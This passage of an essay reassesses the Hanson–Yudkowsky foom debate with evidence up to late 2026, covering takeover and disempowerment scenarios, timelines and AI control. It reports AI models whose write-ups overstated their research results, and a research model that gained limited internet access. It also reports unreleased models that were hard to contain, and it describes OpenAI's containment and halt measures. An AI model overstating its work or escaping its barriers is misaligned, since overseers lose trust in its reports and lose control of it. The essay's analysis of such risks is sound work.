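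Hanson found it plausible that AIs would become powerful, but doubted that they would naturally form a coalition against people. Kokotajlo answered that European powers constantly fought one another and still divided up Africa. AIs with different goals might still have more in common with each other than with people, who would become less and less useful as allies. Many AIs might also be copies of the same model, so there might be no rival groups.

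Kokotajlo had also mentioned how people treat horses. Hanson objected that horses did not build humans, and that humans did not start out each serving a particular horse. Kokotajlo then imagined Atlantis, an island that European traders reach in 1500. Its laws let the inhabitants use European technology but forbid them to understand it, much as people might use inventions that only AIs can understand. The Atlanteans hire Europeans as servants and craftsmen. By 1800 Europeans outnumber them a hundred to one and run almost the whole economy. Kokotajlo thought the Atlanteans would have lost power long before then, even though the change was gradual and the Europeans had begun as their employees.

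The story makes it easier to believe that people could gradually lose power to those who work for them. It does not show that AIs would side with one another, because the Europeans in it already share languages and loyalties. Hanson's own summary of agency research lists coordination among agents as one of the few things that make them harder to manage. If AIs coordinate well, the competition he relies on fails, and an irreversible loss of control becomes more likely even without a foom.

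In a separate discussion of the same post, Hanson said that even if AI might appear within a few decades, working on its risks now would make sense only if there were something useful to do. Kokotajlo had mentioned the possibility of training AIs to be bad at coordinating or rewarding them for betraying one another. Researchers could start testing that idea on simple systems, but they would have to wait for later systems to learn whether the results carry over.

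### The dispute in 2025

In 2022, Hanson considered another worry, that AI might speed up changes in culture and institutions until society became unstable. He answered that this was a fear of change in general, and that people who had it should try to slow all change. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, gives a reason to treat AI differently from other sources of change. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes and fight. Even if no AI plans a coup, that dependence weakens as AI replaces human labour, and losing influence in one area makes it harder for people to defend their influence in the others.

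This argument directly challenges Hanson's comparison with organisations, because firms and states have always needed people. It supports acting while people still have bargaining power. They could still have that power well after advanced AI appears, so this is a weaker case for starting decades ahead than Dai's argument about philosophical problems that are slow to solve.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones asked how much spending the stakes alone could justify. He started from the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people pay to avoid small risks of death. It is about $10 million in the United States, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. If the danger is spread over twenty years, that comes to roughly 5% of GDP a year, provided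 the spending works. Jones also built a model in which the best amount depends on the size of the risk and how effectively money reduces it. He concluded that at least 1% of GDP a year could be justified even without placing any value on future generations.

Jones's calculation does not depend on a foom, and it places a high value on preventing any kind of catastrophe. But Jones assumes that the danger will come within a decade or two and that spending can reduce it. Hanson disputed both assumptions in 2017, and someone who shares his doubts can accept Jones's value for a life and still save the money.

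Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are closer to Hanson. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compared AI to electricity and the internet and expected its largest economic and social effects to take decades. They rejected a fast takeoff, so they saw no need to plan beyond the world they described, in which AI is far more advanced than today but people and organisations remain in control. They wrote that at the start of the Industrial Revolution, it would have been useful to think about what an industrial world would be like but futile to try to predict electricity or computers.

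Narayanan and Kapoor wanted governments to make reducing uncertainty a major policy goal rather than simply save the money. They also wanted governments to prepare for catastrophes mainly through resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand shocks and recover from them. They opposed drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence because they thought such measures would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. Hanson made a similar suggestion in 2017, proposing to improve the institutions that control powerful organisations in general. Such work can begin before anyone knows how advanced AI will be designed, and it is useful even if a foom never comes.

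## What has happened since 2017 to the claims the argument rests on?

In October 2017, two months after Hanson's post, the AI company DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without using human games. It ran on four of Google's TPU chips and reached a superhuman level after three days. Earlier versions had used one neural network to suggest moves and another to judge positions, but AlphaGo Zero used a single network for both and was the strongest version yet.

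In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky took AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. As he understood Hanson, no one lab would get far ahead because an AI would need knowledge that people had built up over centuries and specialised parts that only a whole market of firms could supply. DeepMind had needed neither. In about two years, Go programs had also gone from never seriously threatening a professional to being far better than any human, without any program redesigning itself. Yudkowsky acknowledged that Go is a closed game and that AlphaGo was not a general AI.

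Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and that DeepMind had found another. Most software combines such tools in very complicated ways, and he doubted that any single new tool would let a team overtake the world. He thought the best evidence would be the eventual complexity of broadly capable systems, and he conceded that both views were hard to prove wrong.

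One reader who leaned towards Hanson said he would move the other way if AI systems grew more capable over many years without growing more complex. Large language models have since come fairly close to that. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was mostly one large network of a standard design, yet it could write, translate and program. GPT-3 is better evidence for Yudkowsky than AlphaGo Zero, which only played Go, because Hanson's doubts were about breadth of ability.

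### What would change Hanson's mind?

In 2019 Hanson told AI Impacts that the most persuasive evidence would be a design that greatly outperformed its rivals. Researchers could look for one by building systems with different architectures, varying the effort they put into each, and measuring how much the architecture mattered. An architecture that improved performance by 10% would be useful but would hardly change who leads, while one that improved it by a factor of 10 or 100 could suddenly put one team far ahead of the rest. Hanson accepted that AlphaGo was a lump, but he thought computing had produced lumps of that size for seventy years. He also recalled an analysis in which progress at Go was on trend after adjusting for computing power.

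Hanson also suggested watching jobs. The O*NET database rates how automated about 800 kinds of American jobs are. He had found that the features that predict automation barely changed in twenty years, and that automation had almost no effect on wages or the number of workers. A break in that pattern would be a sign that AI had started to matter.

Hanson was no more worried in 2023. He put the chance of the foom scenario at much less than 1%, although most people who answered a new poll of his Twitter followers named it as their main fear about AI. He argued that a foom requires three rare things at once. A technology must advance in a very large lump, it must improve a broad range of abilities, and a single project must keep it secret for long even though it is powerful. He added that the AI would also have to become an agent with its own goals, those goals would have to change radically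 as it grew, and its owners would have to miss the change despite testing and monitoring it.

These extra conditions make the estimate hard to compare with his earlier ones. An AI that outgrew the world while obeying its owners would count as a foom under his 2017 definition but not under the 2023 version. Anyone deciding whether to start work early needs the probability of the broader 2017 event, which must be at least as high as that of the narrower one.

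Liron Shapira, who later debated Hanson on his own podcast, *Doom Debates*, objected to Hanson's use of the lengths of past economic transitions to predict the length of the next. Hanson had predicted that it would take roughly a decade, long enough for ordinary testing to reveal problems. Shapira argued that to find out whether a 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York would cause human extinction, one would work out what the bomb does, and not care that it destroys an economy faster than any past transition changed one. Hanson answered that Shapira had offered no other basis for estimating rates.

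Shapira's example shows that a known mechanism is a better guide than a trend. But physicists can calculate a bomb's effects, whereas nobody in 2023 could calculate how fast an AI would improve itself. Hanson's faith in testing was also open to doubt. Another commenter pointed out that Heartbleed, a serious flaw in software that protects much of the internet, went unnoticed for about two years.

### How the two men's predictions had done by 2023

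*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, searched the collected debate for predictions that events had since tested and judged Hanson slightly ahead overall.

| Question | Yudkowsky's view | Hanson's view | Whom the post favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is entering facts by hand, as the Cyc project did, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Will AI come before computer copies of human brains? | Yes | Slightly more likely not | Yudkowsky, slightly |
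| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes, as designs converge | Hanson |
| Will improvements to one project's AI help others? | Mostly not | Yes | Hanson |
| Do algorithms matter much more than computing power? | Yes | No | Hanson |
| Can a good design do without humanity's accumulated knowledge? | Largely | No | Neither clearly |
| Will progress come from a few big insights? | Yes | No, from many small ones | Hanson, on one reading |

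The two questions about sharing matter most for a foom. By 2023 most of the field had settled on one design, the transformer, and an improvement to it could help with speech, images and text. The post also counted reusing parts of one network in another as sharing. Some commenters disagreed, saying that two language models can't usefully exchange what they have learned and that developers mostly train new systems from scratch.

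The question about human knowledge was harder to settle. AlphaGo Zero learned Go without it, but DeepMind's later program for the video game *StarCraft II* began by learning from human players, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 on a large share of what people have written. Yudkowsky has said he also predicted how well simple designs would generalise. The post's author searched the debate and found no clear statement of that prediction.

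One commenter gave Yudkowsky a clear advantage on short timelines and very general designs, and gave Hanson one on the importance of computing power, huge investment and large projects that sell their output to the world. By this account, Hanson did better on questions that bear on whether one project can overtake everyone else than on how long work on AI risk can wait.

### How far away is human-level AI?

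Hanson thought AI would probably take centuries at past rates of progress unless people first learned to copy human brains. He distrusted the usual forecasts of forty or fifty years because AI researchers gave much later dates when asked in surveys about jobs. He preferred to ask experienced researchers how far their own specialities had come in twenty years, since they knew which obstacles remained.

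A later survey had the same inconsistency. According to the Effective Altruism Forum post *Even after GPT-4, AI researchers forecasted a 50% chance of …*, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance that every job could be automated by 2116. The two events are nearly the same, so the 69-year gap is a good reason to distrust both dates, but it doesn't show that the later one is right.

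Christiano had estimated a 15% chance that human labour would be obsolete within ten years and a 35% chance within twenty. Hanson called these forecasts extreme. Neither period is over, and the longer one runs into the late 2030s. Human labour is not obsolete at the end of 2026. If it is still not obsolete when the ten years are up, that will be only weak evidence against the 15% estimate.

AI's abilities have nevertheless grown much faster than Hanson's estimate implied. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (October 2026) described how OpenAI's AI had proved the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem in theoretical computer science. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reported that AI could often complete very large programming jobs if the results were easy to check. Proofs and programs are unusually easy to check compared with much human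 work. But these advances go well beyond one tool for one game, and Hanson's estimate of "centuries" now looks very hard to defend.

Forecasters have revised their dates for AGI in both directions. FutureSearch compared the published timelines of well-known forecasters and found that, during 2025, several of them moved their dates later. Everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. These forecasts are opinions, and the forecasters read one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent forecasters.

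In *Robots Took Most Jobs Insurance*, Hanson proposed a way for workers to insure against machines quickly taking most jobs. The event could be defined, for instance, as the share of people in the labour force falling from above 35% to below 10% in under ten years. A fund of stocks, bonds and property would be split into two assets, one that pays out if the event happens by a set date and one that pays out if it doesn't. Workers would buy the first and investors the second. The relative prices of the two assets would also give a rough market estimate of how likely the event is, much like the tracking system he suggested in 2019.

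Hanson was still writing about this insurance in January 2026, before most of the year's advances. It would protect workers' incomes but do nothing to keep AI under control. In The Trajectory's *Robin Hanson*, an undated podcast interview, his main worry was that civilisation is losing its ability to adapt and that a more adaptive successor will replace it.

### Has progress stayed smooth?

In November 2026 OpenAI published a record of its models' pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code, so lower is better. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, analysed the record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) and calculated that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws,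 which relate a model's loss to its size, data and computing power, would suggest a slowdown.

Hanson's claim that innovation comes mostly in small steps may still be right despite the faster progress. Hundreds of small improvements could produce the same acceleration as two or three large ones, and METR's figure does not show which occurred.

His argument for waiting also depends on a fairly steady pace. In 2019 he reasoned that if people had taken many years to get halfway to human-level AI, they were unlikely to cover the other half in the next five. If the first half took seventy years, the second would take another seventy at the same pace, but ten at seven times that pace. This is only an illustration, since METR measured one company's models on one kind of text and nobody knows how loss translates into distance from human-level AI. But even if progress came only in small steps, it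 could speed up enough to eliminate most of the time Hanson was counting on.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outsiders had usually overestimated the number.

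This weakens one of Hanson's better results in the 2023 scoring. The post's author had decided the question about computing power in Hanson's favour, largely because the amount used in training doubled every six months between 2012 and 2020. Kaplan's account moves the answer only part of the way back towards Yudkowsky, who guessed in 2008 that a desktop computer of the time, or perhaps one from 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's. A desktop that performs 10^11 operations a second would need about 30 million years to perform 10^26. Running a mind takes far less computing than training one, but a team that has to train its AI first still can't do that in a basement. Kaplan himself called computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

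Algorithms are also easier to hide than data centres. If algorithms now drive most progress, a project could gain a large lead without outsiders seeing it build anything. Whether it could keep that lead depends on how quickly the ideas leak.

### Is any project pulling away from the rest?

The best public models have only a small lead over their rivals. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka compared the benchmark scores of the best closed models with those of the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the closed models, and Amazon's Ergo was about six months behind. Rivals who match the leaders' scores within months face nothing like the tenfold advantage Hanson asked to see in 2019.

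However, a project could in principle become far more powerful than its rivals while staying the same number of months ahead. If progress becomes seven times faster, a three-month lead represents as much progress as a 21-month lead did before.

Raschka also compared only models that the public can use. Axios (November 2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that those models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Nobody outside the companies can measure this gap well. Since at least two companies have such models, the report describes a small group of leaders rather than one project ahead of everyone.

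The more serious challenge to Hanson is that staff at these companies are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. He expected successful teams to sell access to their discoveries because they would need the money. A company that raises enough from investors, or earns enough from older models, could keep its best system to itself for longer than he assumed. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

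The leading projects are also no longer small. They need enormous data centres and some of the largest investments in the history of technology, which makes the original scenario of an unknown team overtaking the world less likely. But a larger project has less catching up to do. If it starts with a thousandth of the world's capacity, it needs about ten more doublings than the rest of the world to catch up, instead of the twenty it would need if it started with a millionth. A narrow definition of foom would exclude such a project for being too big at the start, even though it would be just as dangerous to everyone else if it succeeded.

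### Can AI improve AI yet?

A foom also needs an AI that can find important improvements to its own design. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, October 2026) tested two models on part of that work. The models had to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently developed, without having seen that method. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated the results.

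This is good evidence that those two models could not replace human researchers at inventing new methods, but weaker evidence about the best systems of December 2026. Epoch AI also tested two newer models, which did better without fully solving the task. However, both already had information about the human method, which makes the test much easier, so their results don't establish how inventive they are.

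AI can speed up research without inventing methods on its own, by writing code, running experiments and looking for mistakes while people choose the direction. The author at Redwood Research had expected progress in 2026 to be a bit slower than in 2025 but changed his mind, partly because AI had become more useful for AI research. METR's finding is consistent with that, though the drop in loss could have other causes. Human researchers with much better tools could produce the faster fall in loss, so it is compatible with the Epoch AI test.

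Some economists now take the feedback seriously. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia who also leads research at Anthropic, warned that fully automating AI research could set off explosive growth within three years (Cole 2026, *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*). Hanson could agree with much of this, since he has long thought that a machine economy might double in weeks, but his question is whether one project would get most of the benefit.

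Hanson's 2017 impression that a foom was still the main reason for urgency fits the concerns of 2026 much less well, because many people who worry about AI no longer consider a foom essential. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, described the view now common among people who work on AI safety. They expect AI to automate most AI research within a few years, then become far more capable than the best humans, and transform the world very soon after that. None of this requires a small project to outgrow everyone else.

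### Are there now real systems with real problems?

In 2019 Hanson told AI Impacts that people should deal with problems when they see something go wrong in a concrete system, and he was sceptical that any big problem had to be solved before such signs appeared. A comment under the 2017 post, *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*, likewise predicted that AI systems would start out weak and improve gradually, so people would learn to control them once "actual versions exist around us".

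In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI described an event that seems to meet Hanson's condition. A research model had gained limited access to the internet, and the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It now trains frontier models without a live internet connection and has its strongest models continually test the barriers meant to contain them. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

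Hanson's own standard therefore supports practical work on AI control now, even for someone who puts the chance of a foom at zero. The engineers were working on a real system, with a specific failure and barriers they could redesign, which is the kind of work he expected to be most useful. The failure was also small enough to leave them time for it.

The episode also supports his premise that owners have good reason to keep control of what they build. OpenAI noticed the problem, stopped its most valuable work for eleven days and paid for the repairs. Hanson could argue that the company should keep doing this and that outsiders still have little to add.

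However, law, competition and public disapproval can restrain a company only if outsiders find out what has gone wrong. They learned the details of this failure from OpenAI itself, more than a month after the pause ended. According to Axios, some insiders think the control problems in the strongest unreleased models are fixable, while others think training should stop. Customers and courts can't tell which group is right, because they have no access to the models.
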